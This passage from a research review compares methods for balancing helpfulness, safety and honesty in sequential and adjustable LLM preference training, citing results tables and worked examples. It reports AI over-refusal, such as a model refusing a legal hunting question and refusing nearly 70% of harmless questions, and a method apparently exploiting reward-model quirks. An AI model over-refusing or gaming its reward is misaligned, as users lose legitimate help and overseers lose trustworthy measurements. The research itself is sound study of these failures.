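At intervals during stage two, Bhandari and colleagues computed the gradient of the first objective on a fixed batch and measured the cosine of the angle between it and the gradient of the current update. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The averages for the eight runs were between −0.007 and 0.028. The researchers conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of degradation. They suggest drift, unequal signals or lack of exposure to the earlier data instead, but did not test these separately.

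The UltraFeedback runs cast doubt on the gradient cosine as a measure of how two objectives interact. Honesty training nearly doubled the instruction-following margin, so the two objectives must have pulled the model in similar directions, yet their cosine was only 0.004. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and noise pulls the cosine towards zero whatever the true relation is. The cosine between two batches of the same objective would be a useful control. Small values can still be meaningful, however. The LoRA matrices have 84 million parameters, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude, so even −0.007 could reflect a real but slight opposition.

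In a second measurement, the movement of the LoRA matrices during stage two was again at a right angle to their position after stage one. This is even weaker evidence, because the position after stage one was still mostly the random numbers that LoRA starts from. Its length was between 48.8 and 49.4 in all eight runs, despite very different data, and the standard starting values for matrices of this size and number have a length of about 48.9. The researchers treat this measurement only as supporting evidence.

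Like the earlier cross-tests, all these results come from single LoRA runs of one model, and they don't test what the model writes.

### Losses over three stages

Losses on earlier objectives can be much larger when researchers train for longer and test what the model writes. Lin and colleagues trained models on safety, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. They made three passes through the data in each stage and used twice Bhandari and colleagues' learning rate. They tested safety with AdvBench and Llama Guard 3, as in the MORA experiments. The table gives the share of harmless answers for ordinary DPO, apparently also trained in sequence, and for their method, OrthAlign.

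| Base model and helpfulness data | Before training | DPO, two stages | DPO, three stages | OrthAlign, two stages | OrthAlign, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 46.7% | 66.5% | 52.7% | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 46.7% | 71.2% | 51.9% | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 20.2% | 51.0% | 27.1% | 80.6% | 78.0% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 20.2% | 45.1% | 39.2% | 90.3% | 88.1% |

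Safety training alone raised Llama 3's score to 90.4%. With UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO kept 45% of that gain after the helpfulness stage and 14% after the truthfulness stage. The 45% figure is less certain because the paper's comparison of training orders gives inconsistent results for the two-stage DPO model. OrthAlign lost less than 3 points in the third stage in every case.

A rough version of the addition test suggests that the later training caused more forgetting than the conflict in the data explains. Percentages don't add, so this version uses their log-odds instead. Helpfulness training alone lowered the share of harmless answers from 46.7% to 38.5%. Applying the same shift in log-odds to the safety-trained model predicts 87% harmless answers, far above the 66.5% that DPO achieved. The same calculation predicts a helpfulness win rate of 66%, and DPO reached 72.3%, so the later objective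 gained at the expense of the earlier one. OrthAlign came close to the prediction for safety, at 88.1%, and slightly exceeded it for helpfulness, at 69.9%.

These results seem to contradict the PKU-SafeRLHF run in which safety improved during helpfulness training. The helpfulness data probably explains part of the difference, since training on PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness pairs made the original model safer, while training on UltraFeedback's made it less safe. The type of test may matter too, because the PKU-SafeRLHF figures come from fixed pairs and these results come from answers the models wrote.

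### How OrthAlign separates the updates

Each weight matrix in a language model turns an input into an output. Any change to the matrix can be broken down, by a standard technique called singular value decomposition, into a list of output directions and the strength of the change along each. OrthAlign applies this to the change made by safety training. It treats the strongest directions, 16 per matrix in these experiments, as the ones that carry safety, and confines the next stage to a selection of the others. If $\hat U$ is the matrix whose columns are the permitted directions, every update becomes

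$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = \hat U \hat U^{\top}\, \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}},$$

with the sign and learning rate left out. Multiplying by $\hat U \hat U^{\top}$ removes any part of the update that would write to a protected direction.

To decide how many directions to permit, the program strengthens some unused ones and measures how much safety declines. It measures safety as the average amount by which the model makes the preferred safety answers more likely than the reference model does, counting decreases as zero. Lin and colleagues require at least two thirds of the original value to remain. In their example, the value fell from 3.72 to 2.50 with 12 extra directions and to 2.45 with 13, so the rule permits 12.

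When the researchers set the number of directions by hand, safety fell from 93.8% with 12 directions to 81.3% with 26, while the helpfulness win rate stayed between about 64% and 66% with 14 or more directions.

The paper's theoretical guarantee is weaker than its results. The theorem's inequality limits how far a safety score can rise (higher is safer), although the paper presents it as a limit on lost safety. The theorem also defines the protected directions by the curvature of that score, whereas the program takes them from the weight changes.

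The claim that the objectives don't interfere is also too strong. When Lin and colleagues trained on helpfulness first instead, the final helpfulness win rate was 61.9%, compared with 77.2% for helpfulness training alone, so OrthAlign kept less than half of the gain over the starting model's 50%. Some of this loss probably comes from the ordinary conflict between the objectives, which no choice of directions can remove. The tests also don't measure over-refusal.

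### Six tasks and a replay buffer

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a longer sequence of training stages on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The six datasets covered general conversation, question answering, safety and helpfulness from HH-RLHF, more safety data from *Safe RLHF*, and truthfulness. The study measured forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in a task's score between the end of its own stage and the end of the whole sequence. The next table uses scores from an automated judge, averaged over the tasks.

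| Method | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Replay of earlier data | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| O-LoRA (orthogonal updates) | −18.3 | 48.7 |
| L2P (separate learned prompts) | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All tasks trained together | – | 57.0 |

Backward transfer is misleading on its own. L2P forgot nothing but had the lowest final score because it had learned little. O-LoRA forgot twice as much as plain training, but its final score was still 9 points higher.

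Replay means mixing examples from earlier stages into the current one. Plain replay raised the final score by 9.4 points. It also reduced forgetting by two thirds, from −13.4 to −4.5, as measured by an average of the judge's scores and two measures of word overlap. LifeAlign also uses replay. After each task, it adds a random 20% of that task's data to a fixed-size buffer, which it mixes into the next task's data.

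LifeAlign makes two further changes. Its loss multiplies the DPO loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes sure of a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FPO}} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2 \log \sigma(m),$$

where $m$ is the reward margin. The paper describes this as nearly identical to DPO for pairs the model hasn't yet learned, but at a margin of zero the factor is 0.25 and the gradient is about 60% of DPO's. At a margin of 3 the gradient is under 1% of DPO's, so old pairs that the model still ranks confidently have almost no effect.

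The second change comes after each stage. The program discards the weakest parts of the new LoRA update, then splits the rest into a component that overlaps with earlier updates and a component orthogonal to them. It halves the overlapping component and keeps the orthogonal one in full.

Backward transfer was −7.0 with replay alone, −4.5 with the new loss added, 0.0 with the filtered updates added, and +1.3 with both. Filtering accounted for most of the improvement, but this comparison doesn't show how much of its effect came from discarding weak parts and how much came from halving the overlap.

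These results are averages over very different tasks, so they can't show how much safety the model lost. Every stage also included supervised fine-tuning before DPO, at 20 times DPO's learning rate, and that step may have caused much of the forgetting.

### What enforced orthogonality adds

If updates are already nearly at right angles, a method that forces them to be so might seem pointless. The papers measure different things, however. Bhandari and colleagues treat all the LoRA parameters as one long list of numbers and compare directions in that space. OrthAlign restricts where each matrix can write its output. Take two changes to the same small matrix:

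$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

As lists of numbers, the two changes are exactly at right angles, so their cosine is zero, but both affect the first output. For the input $(1, -1)$, the first change adds 1 to that output and the second subtracts 1, so the later update completely cancels the earlier one. OrthAlign would rule out the second change. Updates can therefore interfere seriously even when their cosine is near zero, and OrthAlign's restriction can prevent interference even when the cosine is exactly zero.

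LifeAlign's filter, like the cosine, works on lists of numbers. If its updates were as close to right angles as the cosines above suggest, the overlapping component would be tiny and halving it would change almost nothing. Yet Li and colleagues got the best results by halving it (a setting of 0.5), and worse results both when they removed it (0, full orthogonality) and when they left the update unchanged (1). Their updates may have overlapped much more, or the peak may be partly noise. If the peak is real, some overlap is useful, as expected when two tasks call for similar behaviour. The forgetting under O-LoRA is another reason to doubt that right angles are enough to prevent it.

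Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theoretical reason why updates that start at right angles to safety may not stay there. A two-parameter example shows the idea. Suppose the model's safety depends only on $b$, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa b^2$, and the new task's loss is $-a + \gamma ab$. Both parameters start at zero. The task's first update changes only $a$, so it looks harmless. But once $a$ has moved, the gradient for $b$ is no longer zero. After a short training time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $-\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$, which makes the safety loss

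$$\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa b^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\kappa\gamma^2 t^4.$$

Doubling the training time then multiplies the loss by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a bound of this form for fine-tuning in general, if safety depends strongly on only a few directions and the curvature of the new loss bends training towards them. Their proof covers early training and assumes for simplicity that the starting model is already optimal for every skill. It concerns fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics, so it might explain degradation under sequential DPO but has not been shown to.

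They also argue that methods which project updates away from the directions important to safety deal only with the starting point. This criticism seems too strong for a method that projects every update. In the example, removing the $b$ component at each step would keep the safety loss at zero. In a real network, however, the important directions can change as the model does, so a developer may need to recompute them during a long training stage.

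### Loss of general ability and the choice of data

General abilities such as reasoning and coding are also earlier objectives, although no preference pairs represent them. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) introduces BALIGN, a method that reduces the alignment tax on these abilities by training on fewer, carefully chosen pairs. BALIGN gives each pair a risk score with three parts.

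The first part is the gap $d$ between the original model's average log-probabilities per token for the better and the worse answer. If the gap is large and positive, the model already has the preference and the pair teaches little. If it is large and negative, reversing it takes a big change to the model. The risk is

$$\alpha \max(0, -d) + (1-\alpha)\max(0, d).$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the setting for Llama 3.1, a positive gap counts three times as much as a negative one of the same size. The second part is the difference in length between the two answers, and the third is how much vocabulary the pair shares with a set of general tasks. BALIGN rescales the three parts, adds them up and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total.

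Kim and colleagues first divided HH-RLHF into five groups and trained a separate model on each. The next table compares the lowest-risk and highest-risk groups. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, instruction-following, reasoning, code and mathematics.

| Basis for the risk score | Loss of general ability, lowest → highest risk | Gain in preference accuracy, lowest → highest risk |
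|---|---|---|
| Gap under the original model | 0.08 → 3.48 | 3.33 → 1.75 |
| Difference in length | 0.38 → 2.19 | 3.20 → 3.12 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.95 → 0.85 | 3.80 → 1.67 |

The first two parts predict the loss of general ability. Shared vocabulary predicts how much the model learns from the pairs, but not this loss, which counts against the paper's explanation that pairs resembling general tasks interfere with those tasks.

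Training Llama 3.1 on all the safety pairs lowered its general ability by 5.42 points. Training on a random 5% lowered it by 1.08 points, and training on the 5% chosen by BALIGN lowered it by 0.93. Most of the difference therefore came from using less data rather than from how BALIGN chose it. The choice mattered more for safety accuracy, which rose by 10.82 points with BALIGN, 7.00 with the random sample and 8.67 with all the data. On Qwen2.5, general ability fell by 1.49 points with all the data, 0.70 with the random sample and 0.13 with BALIGN.

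The evidence for safety is weak. Even the best Llama model ranked only 56.1% of the safety pairs correctly, and the study's safety measure did not involve answers the models wrote. The filter could also remove pairs that safety training needs. A pair in which the original model strongly prefers a dangerous answer has a large negative gap, and a pair with a short refusal and long harmful instructions has a large difference in length. Before using such a filter, a developer should try a random 5% of the data, which needs no scoring. A developer who does use the filter should exempt severe harms from it.

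### Testing after each stage

The addition test suggests a way to forecast how the second stage will affect the first objective. Before that stage, the developer trains a separate copy of the original model on only the second objective, at the intended $\beta$, and measures its margins on the first objective's test pairs. Adding these to the first-stage model's margins, pair by pair, predicts both the average margin and the accuracy after stage two. The forecast requires one extra training run, or less if the developer trains the copy on a sample of the data.

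If the actual loss matches the forecast, the conflict comes from the second dataset and reversing the order won't help. The developer should change the weights or improve the data, for example with merged prompts like MORA's. If the loss is clearly larger than the forecast, the model is forgetting, and replay or restricted updates are more promising.

After each stage, and several times during it, the developer should repeat the same tests for every objective trained so far:

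| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Margin and accuracy on held-out pairs, measured against the original model | losses on the trained preferences, including those an average hides |
| Harmful requests, with answers the model writes itself | lost safety that fixed pairs miss |
| Harmless requests that look dangerous | over-refusal |
| Ordinary requests, compared with the previous stage's model | lost helpfulness |
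| Benchmarks of reasoning, code and knowledge | alignment tax on general ability |

None of these studies tested a stopping rule. OrthAlign's two-thirds requirement is a reasonable starting point for objectives other than safety, if developers apply it to both accuracy and the margin. The requirement would have stopped the HH-RLHF run, where helpfulness kept only 31% of its margin after safety training. It would also have stopped the PKU-SafeRLHF run in which the helpfulness margin doubled, because accuracy kept only 43% of its gain over 50%.

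The developer should set a maximum harmful response rate for each serious category before training, and stop training when a checkpoint exceeds it. The share of an earlier safety gain that remains is the wrong standard, because losing a third of the gain could mean thousands of additional dangerous answers in a widely used product.

A small change in safety between two checkpoints may be due to chance. To check, the developer can give both checkpoints the same prompts and count how many answers became unsafe, $u$, and how many became safe, $s$. The difference is unlikely to be chance if $u - s$ is more than $2\sqrt{u+s}$. Suppose that among 1,000 harmful requests, 30 answers became unsafe and 12 became safe. The difference of 18 is above the threshold of 13.0, so the developer should stop and return to an earlier checkpoint. If the counts were 15 and 9, the difference of 6 would be below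 the threshold of 9.8, and the developer should test more prompts.

### When to replay old data

Replay is worth trying when a loss exceeds the forecast, or from the start when the new data contains no prompts like those of an earlier stage. LifeAlign's 20% is the only proportion with evidence here, and the paper doesn't compare it with others. At that rate, with 10,000 new pairs per stage and no limit on the buffer, replayed pairs grow from 17% of the data in the second stage to 38% in the fourth and half in the sixth.

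LifeAlign discards the oldest examples when its buffer is full, so if a model is trained on safety first, its safety examples would be the first to go. The developer should reserve part of the buffer for safety and fill it with both a random sample and pairs that the model now gets wrong.

The choice of reference model also affects how strongly replayed pairs influence training. Suppose an old safety pair has a margin of 3 against the original model. If replay uses the latest model as the reference, the pair's margin starts again at zero and its gradient factor is 0.50. The model is then trained on the old preference a second time, which raises that preference's weight in the final balance. If replay uses the original model as the reference, the factor is 0.05 and rises only if the model begins to lose the preference. The original model is therefore the better reference for preventing forgetting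 without changing the target. The developer can store the reference log-probabilities with each pair, so replayed and new pairs can share a batch.

If all the old data is still available, the developer should also compare the result with a model trained on the old and new data together. This joint training scored about as well as LifeAlign and doesn't need a buffer or filtered updates, but the developer must retrain on the whole collection for each new objective.

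## Keeping the balance adjustable after training

The methods described so far fix the balance between helpfulness and safety during training, so developers must retrain the model to change it. But one model may serve both a hospital pharmacy and a homework site for children, which need different balances. Some researchers therefore train one model whose balance can be set in the prompt. Others train several models and combine them to produce the requested balance.

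### Scores in the prompt

Guo and colleagues introduced controllable preference optimisation in 2024. The method puts a preference score, such as Helpfulness:5, before the user's request and trains the model in two stages to match its responses to that score.

Stage one is supervised fine-tuning. The training program takes example answers that already have ratings, writes the ratings into the prompt as scores $c$, and trains the model to produce each answer:

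$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid c, x)\big].$$

A mediocre answer is still useful here because the model learns from it what Helpfulness:3 means. Some examples have one score and others have two or three, so the training data also includes combinations of scores.

Stage two is DPO with the scores still in the prompt. Each prompt comes with four answers from different models, and the program ranks them by a value that depends on the requested scores:

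$$R = \sum_i \omega_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if the prompt sets a score for objective } i \\ p_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the answer's rating on objective $i$ and $c_i$ is the requested score. An answer loses value if its rating is above or below a requested score, and gains value on every objective for which the prompt requests no score. Guo and colleagues used three objectives (helpfulness, honesty and safety, which they call harmlessness), gave them equal weights $\omega_i$, and set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

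Take the request for the acquaintance's address, with only helpfulness and safety and a weight of 0.5 on each. Suppose the full instructions, A, have ratings of 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The bare refusal, B, has 1 and 5, and the safe partial answer, C, has 3 and 5. If the prompt says Helpfulness:5, C misses the requested score by 2 and keeps its full safety rating, so its value is $0.5 \times (-0.5 \times 2) + 0.5 \times 5 = 2$. The other values follow in the same way:

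| Scores in the prompt | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness:5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | C, B, A |
| Helpfulness:1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | B, C, A |
| Safety:5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | A and C tie, then B |
| Safety:1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A, C, B |
| Helpfulness:5 and Safety:5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | C, then A and B tie |

B and C swap places between the first two rows. A model that ignored the score would get one of those two pairs wrong, so it has to learn to use the score.

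The table also shows two weaknesses. At Safety:5, the dangerous answer ties with the safe but partial one, because with $\lambda = 0.5$ one extra point of helpfulness offsets a two-point shortfall in safety. The requested score is therefore a preference, not a minimum. At Safety:1, the program deliberately trains the model to choose the dangerous answer.

The ranking also depends on the scale of the ratings. In UltraSafety, the dataset of 3,000 harmful instructions that Guo and colleagues built for this work, each answer has a safety rating of either 0 or 1. If safety were rated that way here and helpfulness still ran from 1 to 5, A would tie with C at Helpfulness:5 instead of coming last.

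Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with about 114,000 examples in the supervised stage and 120,000 preference pairs in the DPO stage. They tested helpfulness on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, at each of the five settings:

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.11 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| Supervised stage, then plain DPO | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
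| Supervised stage, then DPO on re-ranked pairs | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |

Plain DPO nearly erased the control taught in the supervised stage, presumably because its labels favour the same answer whatever the score, so training doesn't penalise the model for ignoring the score. Re-ranking the pairs restored the control and widened its range. The effect is very uneven across settings, though. Moving from 2 to 3 adds 3.2 points, while moving from 4 to 5 adds almost nothing.

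### Reading the Mistral results closely

The paper's main claim is that controllable preference optimisation eases the conflict between the objectives, averaging 7.69 compared with 6.38 for DPO. The 7.69 average takes each benchmark's result from a different setting. The table below separates the results by setting and includes Curry-DPO, a variant that trains on the objectives in separate iterations. The honesty scores come from a test for made-up facts, and the safety scores come from 200 attack prompts.

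| Model or setting | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Helpfulness:5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty:5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Harmlessness:5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Headline result | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

No single setting averages more than 6.71, the same as Curry-DPO. To get 7.69 in use, someone would have to know in advance whether the next prompt is an ordinary question, a test of facts or an attack, and set the score accordingly. Attack prompts are written to make that hard to tell. Selecting results in the same way from two of the paper's baselines gives an average of 7.66 without any new training, using Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for helpfulness and honesty and LLaMA2-7B-chat for safety.

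Each single setting beats both DPO and Curry-DPO on its own benchmark, so a developer who knows what a product is for can get a better model for that purpose by changing a few words. Honesty:5 also beats DPO on all three measures, but its lead on safety is much too small to rely on with 200 prompts.

The paper describes those safety figures as grades from 1 to 10, but one of the results for a single level of attack is 0.27, and an average of such grades can't be below 1. The figures fit a different reading, in which GPT-4 judged each answer harmless or harmful and the paper reports the harmless share multiplied by 10. The results at the three levels of attack match whole numbers of harmless answers out of 69, 57 and 74 prompts, which add up to 200. On this reading, 7.30 means that about 73% of the answers were harmless. The same applies to the safety scores for four open models that the first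 section quoted from the same table.

Putting Harmlessness:5 in the prompt cuts the MT-Bench score from 7.11 to 4.09, although MT-Bench contains hardly anything dangerous. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the answers were refusals, but the model may have learned to treat a harmlessness score as a cue to decline, because it learned what the score means largely from harmful requests, where declining is usually right. An easy way to test this would be to train the model on ordinary requests with Harmlessness:5 in the prompt, paired with helpful answers.

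The table doesn't show results on all three benchmarks for the most useful setting, with all three scores at 5. One published example suggests that this setting could work well. Asked how to hide money from law enforcement, the model with Helpfulness:5 and Honesty:5 listed methods such as shell companies. With Harmlessness:5 added, it discouraged the idea and explained lawful ways to protect savings. The last row of the worked example favours this kind of answer, but this is only one answer, and the researchers selected it.

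### Weights in the prompt

Later methods mostly tell the model how to weigh the objectives against each other instead of what level to reach on each. The difference matters when the objectives don't conflict. A bread recipe can be fully helpful and fully safe, so a model told to weigh the two equally can still write its best recipe, whereas a model told to hit Helpfulness:3 must write a worse one.

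Rewards-in-Context, from 2024, falls between the two approaches. The user states a balance between the objectives, a formula converts it into a target reward for each one, and the prompt includes those targets. The model is trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers labelled with their actual rewards, then by rounds of writing new answers and learning from the best of them. The method is simple, but the developer has to know the range of each reward beforehand, and the model only imitates existing answers.

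He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, replace imitation with reinforcement learning. Their method, MOC, puts a list of weights $p$ in the prompt. Unlike PAMA, it lets the developer choose a point on the Pareto front. At each step it maximises

$$c_1\, p^{\top} J \;-\; c_2\, \max\!\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\bar R,\, p) - \phi\big), \qquad c_1 + c_2 = 1,$$

where $J$ holds the reinforcement learning objective for each reward, $\bar R$ holds the average rewards, MSE is the mean squared difference and $\phi$ is a tolerance. The left-hand term is the usual weighted sum. The other term pulls the average rewards towards the weights themselves. The program sets $c_1$ and $c_2$ with PAMA's rule of taking the shortest combination of the two gradients, and it estimates that combination from quantities the algorithm has already computed, so training costs about as much as ordinary reinforcement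 learning on one reward. He and colleagues could train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single A6000 graphics card.

Pulling rewards towards weights only makes sense if the rewards are on a suitable scale. It also pushes down any reward that is above its weight. Suppose the prompt gives safety a weight of 0.2 and helpfulness 0.8, and their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. The penalty then pushes safety down and helpfulness up, even if the model could become more helpful without becoming less safe. A user may want this for a preference such as humour, but for safety a developer would be wiser to penalise only rewards that fall below the weight.

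On prompts from HH-RLHF, with eleven settings of the weights, MOC reached a hypervolume of 10.2 on safety and helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context reached 9.3, separate models for five of those settings reached 9.0, and rewarded soups, which averages the parameters of single-objective models, reached 8.9. MOC also behaved sensibly at weights not used in training, although these all lay between weights that were. All the scores came from reward models, and He and colleagues acknowledge that human judgements would be stronger evidence.

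### Which balances to practise

A model that reads weights from its prompt must be trained on a selection of them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found that the best selection depends on the objectives. When they drew most of the weights from near an equal balance, the model learned a good front for safety against helpfulness, but the front for humour against helpfulness collapsed. Drawing weights from near the extremes restored it.

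Their method, MAESTRO, lets the selection change during training. The prompt states the balance in words, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard way to generate random proportions that add up to 1, supplies the numbers. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw eight sets of weights, let the current model answer a prompt with each, and compute the weighted reward of every answer.
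2. Shift the distribution towards the weights that earned the least.
3. Draw 64 new sets of weights from the shifted distribution, and train the model on them with PPO.

Step 1 replaces each raw reward with roughly the share of the batch that it exceeds. Otherwise an objective with larger numbers would dominate the choice.

Lee and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on BeaverTails and measured the Pareto front between safety and helpfulness, averaging over five runs. Their comparison includes Bone Soups, a version of rewarded soups that trains each starting model on an uneven mixture of the rewards, and Panacea, which feeds the reward weights into the model's adapter layers instead of the prompt. The last column gives the weighted reward at the balance where each method performed worst.

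| Method | GPU-hours | Hypervolume | Reward at the worst-served balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.8 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.5 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.6 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.7 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.6 | 0.76 |

Training a separate model for each of eleven balances took 102 GPU-hours in total, so MAESTRO used about as many GPU-hours as one of those runs. The top methods ranked in the same order when Lee and colleagues scored the same answers with reward models that hadn't been used in training. Rewards-in-Context did badly on that test, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of the reward models it was trained with. It beat rewarded soups in the MOC experiments but lost to them here, so its ranking depends heavily on the data and settings. Panacea's figures come from a reimplementation because no usable version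 of its code was available.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from choosing the weights adversarially. When balancing safety against helpfulness, a fixed distribution concentrated near an equal balance covered the same range as MAESTRO, with a slightly worse trade-off. MAESTRO's advantage was large only for humour. A low weighted reward is also an imperfect sign of poor training. If two objectives conflict sharply, even a perfectly trained model gets a lower weighted reward at an equal balance than at either extreme, and MAESTRO will keep training it there anyway.

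One of the published examples shows that a high safety weight can cause over-refusal. Asked "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?", the model at equal weights listed animals such as deer and ducks, and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on safety, it replied that it couldn't answer the question, although hunting is legal in most places. An adjustable model can therefore over-refuse at its highest safety setting even when its middle settings are good. Lee and colleagues did not measure how common such refusals are.

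### Combining parameters

Developers can also train a separate model for each objective and combine them afterwards, instead of training one model that takes the desired balance as an instruction. Rewarded soups, introduced in 2023, averages the models' parameters in the requested proportions. P-SACPO uses a related method, averaging the models from its two training stages. Developers can then produce a new balance in seconds, without further training.

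Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, add models trained to behave badly. They run DPO four times from the same starting model: on helpfulness labels, on the same labels reversed, on safety labels, and on those reversed. Subtracting the parameters of the unhelpful model from those of the helpful one gives a preference vector for helpfulness, and safety works the same way. The developer then adds the vectors to the starting model with chosen strengths:

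$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_H\,(\theta_{H+} - \theta_{H-}) + \eta_S\,(\theta_{S+} - \theta_{S-}).$$

Liang and colleagues trained three models on PKU-SafeRLHF and set both strengths to 1. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 are based on GPT-4o's grades. They measured refusals on TruthfulQA, whose questions are benign, and times on eight H100 graphics cards.

| Method | Helpfulness | Safety | Harmless questions refused | Training time |
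|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| *Safe RLHF* | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |

Models using preference vectors were somewhat less safe than those trained with the two reinforcement learning methods, but they refused about half as many harmless questions. Human judges found the same pattern when they ranked answers to 100 questions. Preference vectors won 77.5% of the helpfulness comparisons and 52.2% of the safety comparisons, while rewarded soups won 38.4% and 58.6%. This is a good trade-off between helpfulness and safety, but the paper's description of the safety as comparable is generous.

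Reversed labels seem to help. Llama 3.1's safety score from the reward model was 1.27 with only the two well-behaved models and 3.25 with the full method. Part of the improvement may come from moving the model further in the same direction. The changes produced by the original and the reversed labels pointed in roughly opposite directions, with cosines of about −0.7. If the two changes are equally long, their difference is about 1.8 times as long as either, so at the same strength the full method moves the model almost twice as far. Multiplying the well-behaved changes by 1.8 would be a fair control.

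When Liang and colleagues built the vectors with PPO instead of DPO, both reward-model scores rose, to 2.47 for helpfulness and 5.93 for safety. A developer who looked only at these scores would have chosen the resulting model, even though it refused 69.8% of the harmless questions.

New objectives are easy to add without retraining the old vectors, but they interfere with the old objectives. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, adding vectors for honesty and for emotionally supportive counselling lowered the safety score from 3.59 to 2.67 and the helpfulness score from 1.39 to 1.01. Safety therefore needs to be tested again each time the objectives change.

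Combining parameters works well for a developer who wants a few fixed products from one set of training runs, but less well when users each want their own balance, because every balance is a different set of parameters to load and serve. If the balance is set in the prompt, one copy of the model can answer all of these users at once.

### Mixing predictions while the model writes

Combining next-word predictions avoids merging parameters. MOD, which SIPO uses, does this with separately trained models. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, need only one model and no training. They run it several times in parallel, each time with an instruction describing one objective, and mix the results:

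$$\pi'(y_i) \;\propto\; \pi(y_i \mid \text{all instructions}) \prod_k \pi(y_i \mid \text{instruction } k)^{w_k},$$

where $y_i$ is the next word or part of a word. A further 80 small updates for each word then strengthen whatever the instructions changed.

MATO also adjusts the weights as the answer grows. It tracks how strongly the text so far reflects each instruction, using the log of the ratio between the model's probabilities with and without the instruction, and calls the running total $\hat R_k$. The weight for the next word is

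$$w_k \;\propto\; w_k^{\text{initial}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\hat R_k}{\tau}\right),$$

so an objective that has fallen behind gets more influence.

Shifting weight away from whichever objective is ahead is sensible for tone and style but could be risky for safety. Suppose the developer gives safety a weight of 0.9 and helpfulness 0.1, and the answer opens with a long warning that puts safety 3 points ahead. At $\tau = 1$, the value used in the experiments, the weight on safety drops to 0.31 for the next word, so unsafe instructions that follow the warning could be penalised less. Nobody has tested whether this happens, because Luo and colleagues varied the balance only between helpfulness and humour. A developer could prevent it by keeping the weight on safety at or above its initial value.

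On a test with four stated preferences for each question, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 satisfied all four in 75% of its answers with MATO and in 70% with the preferences written into one prompt. With Llama 3.1, the figures were 73% and 66%. MATO's main advantage over simple prompting was better control over the balance between preferences. Changing the stated weights in an ordinary prompt shifted the balance between helpfulness and humour unevenly, while MATO gave a much better spread of balances between the two.

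Mixing moves computation from training to use. MATO takes 0.16 seconds per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 0.05 for a trained model, so a 300-token answer takes 48 seconds instead of 15. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait somewhat. In the same comparison, training took 3.4 hours for Rewards-in-Context and 131 hours for MOD. Mixing is most attractive for trying out a balance before training a model on it.

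### Who may set the safety score

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) argue that the companies that deploy an adjustable model should choose its safety settings, because a single standard can't fit different cultures and uses, and retraining a model for each is too expensive. Their model learns to follow a written description of what is acceptable. The description is in the system prompt, the part of the input that the deploying company controls, and only authorised people can edit it. A studio that makes violent games could then allow bloody scenes without also allowing advice on weapons, a distinction that a single numerical setting can't express.

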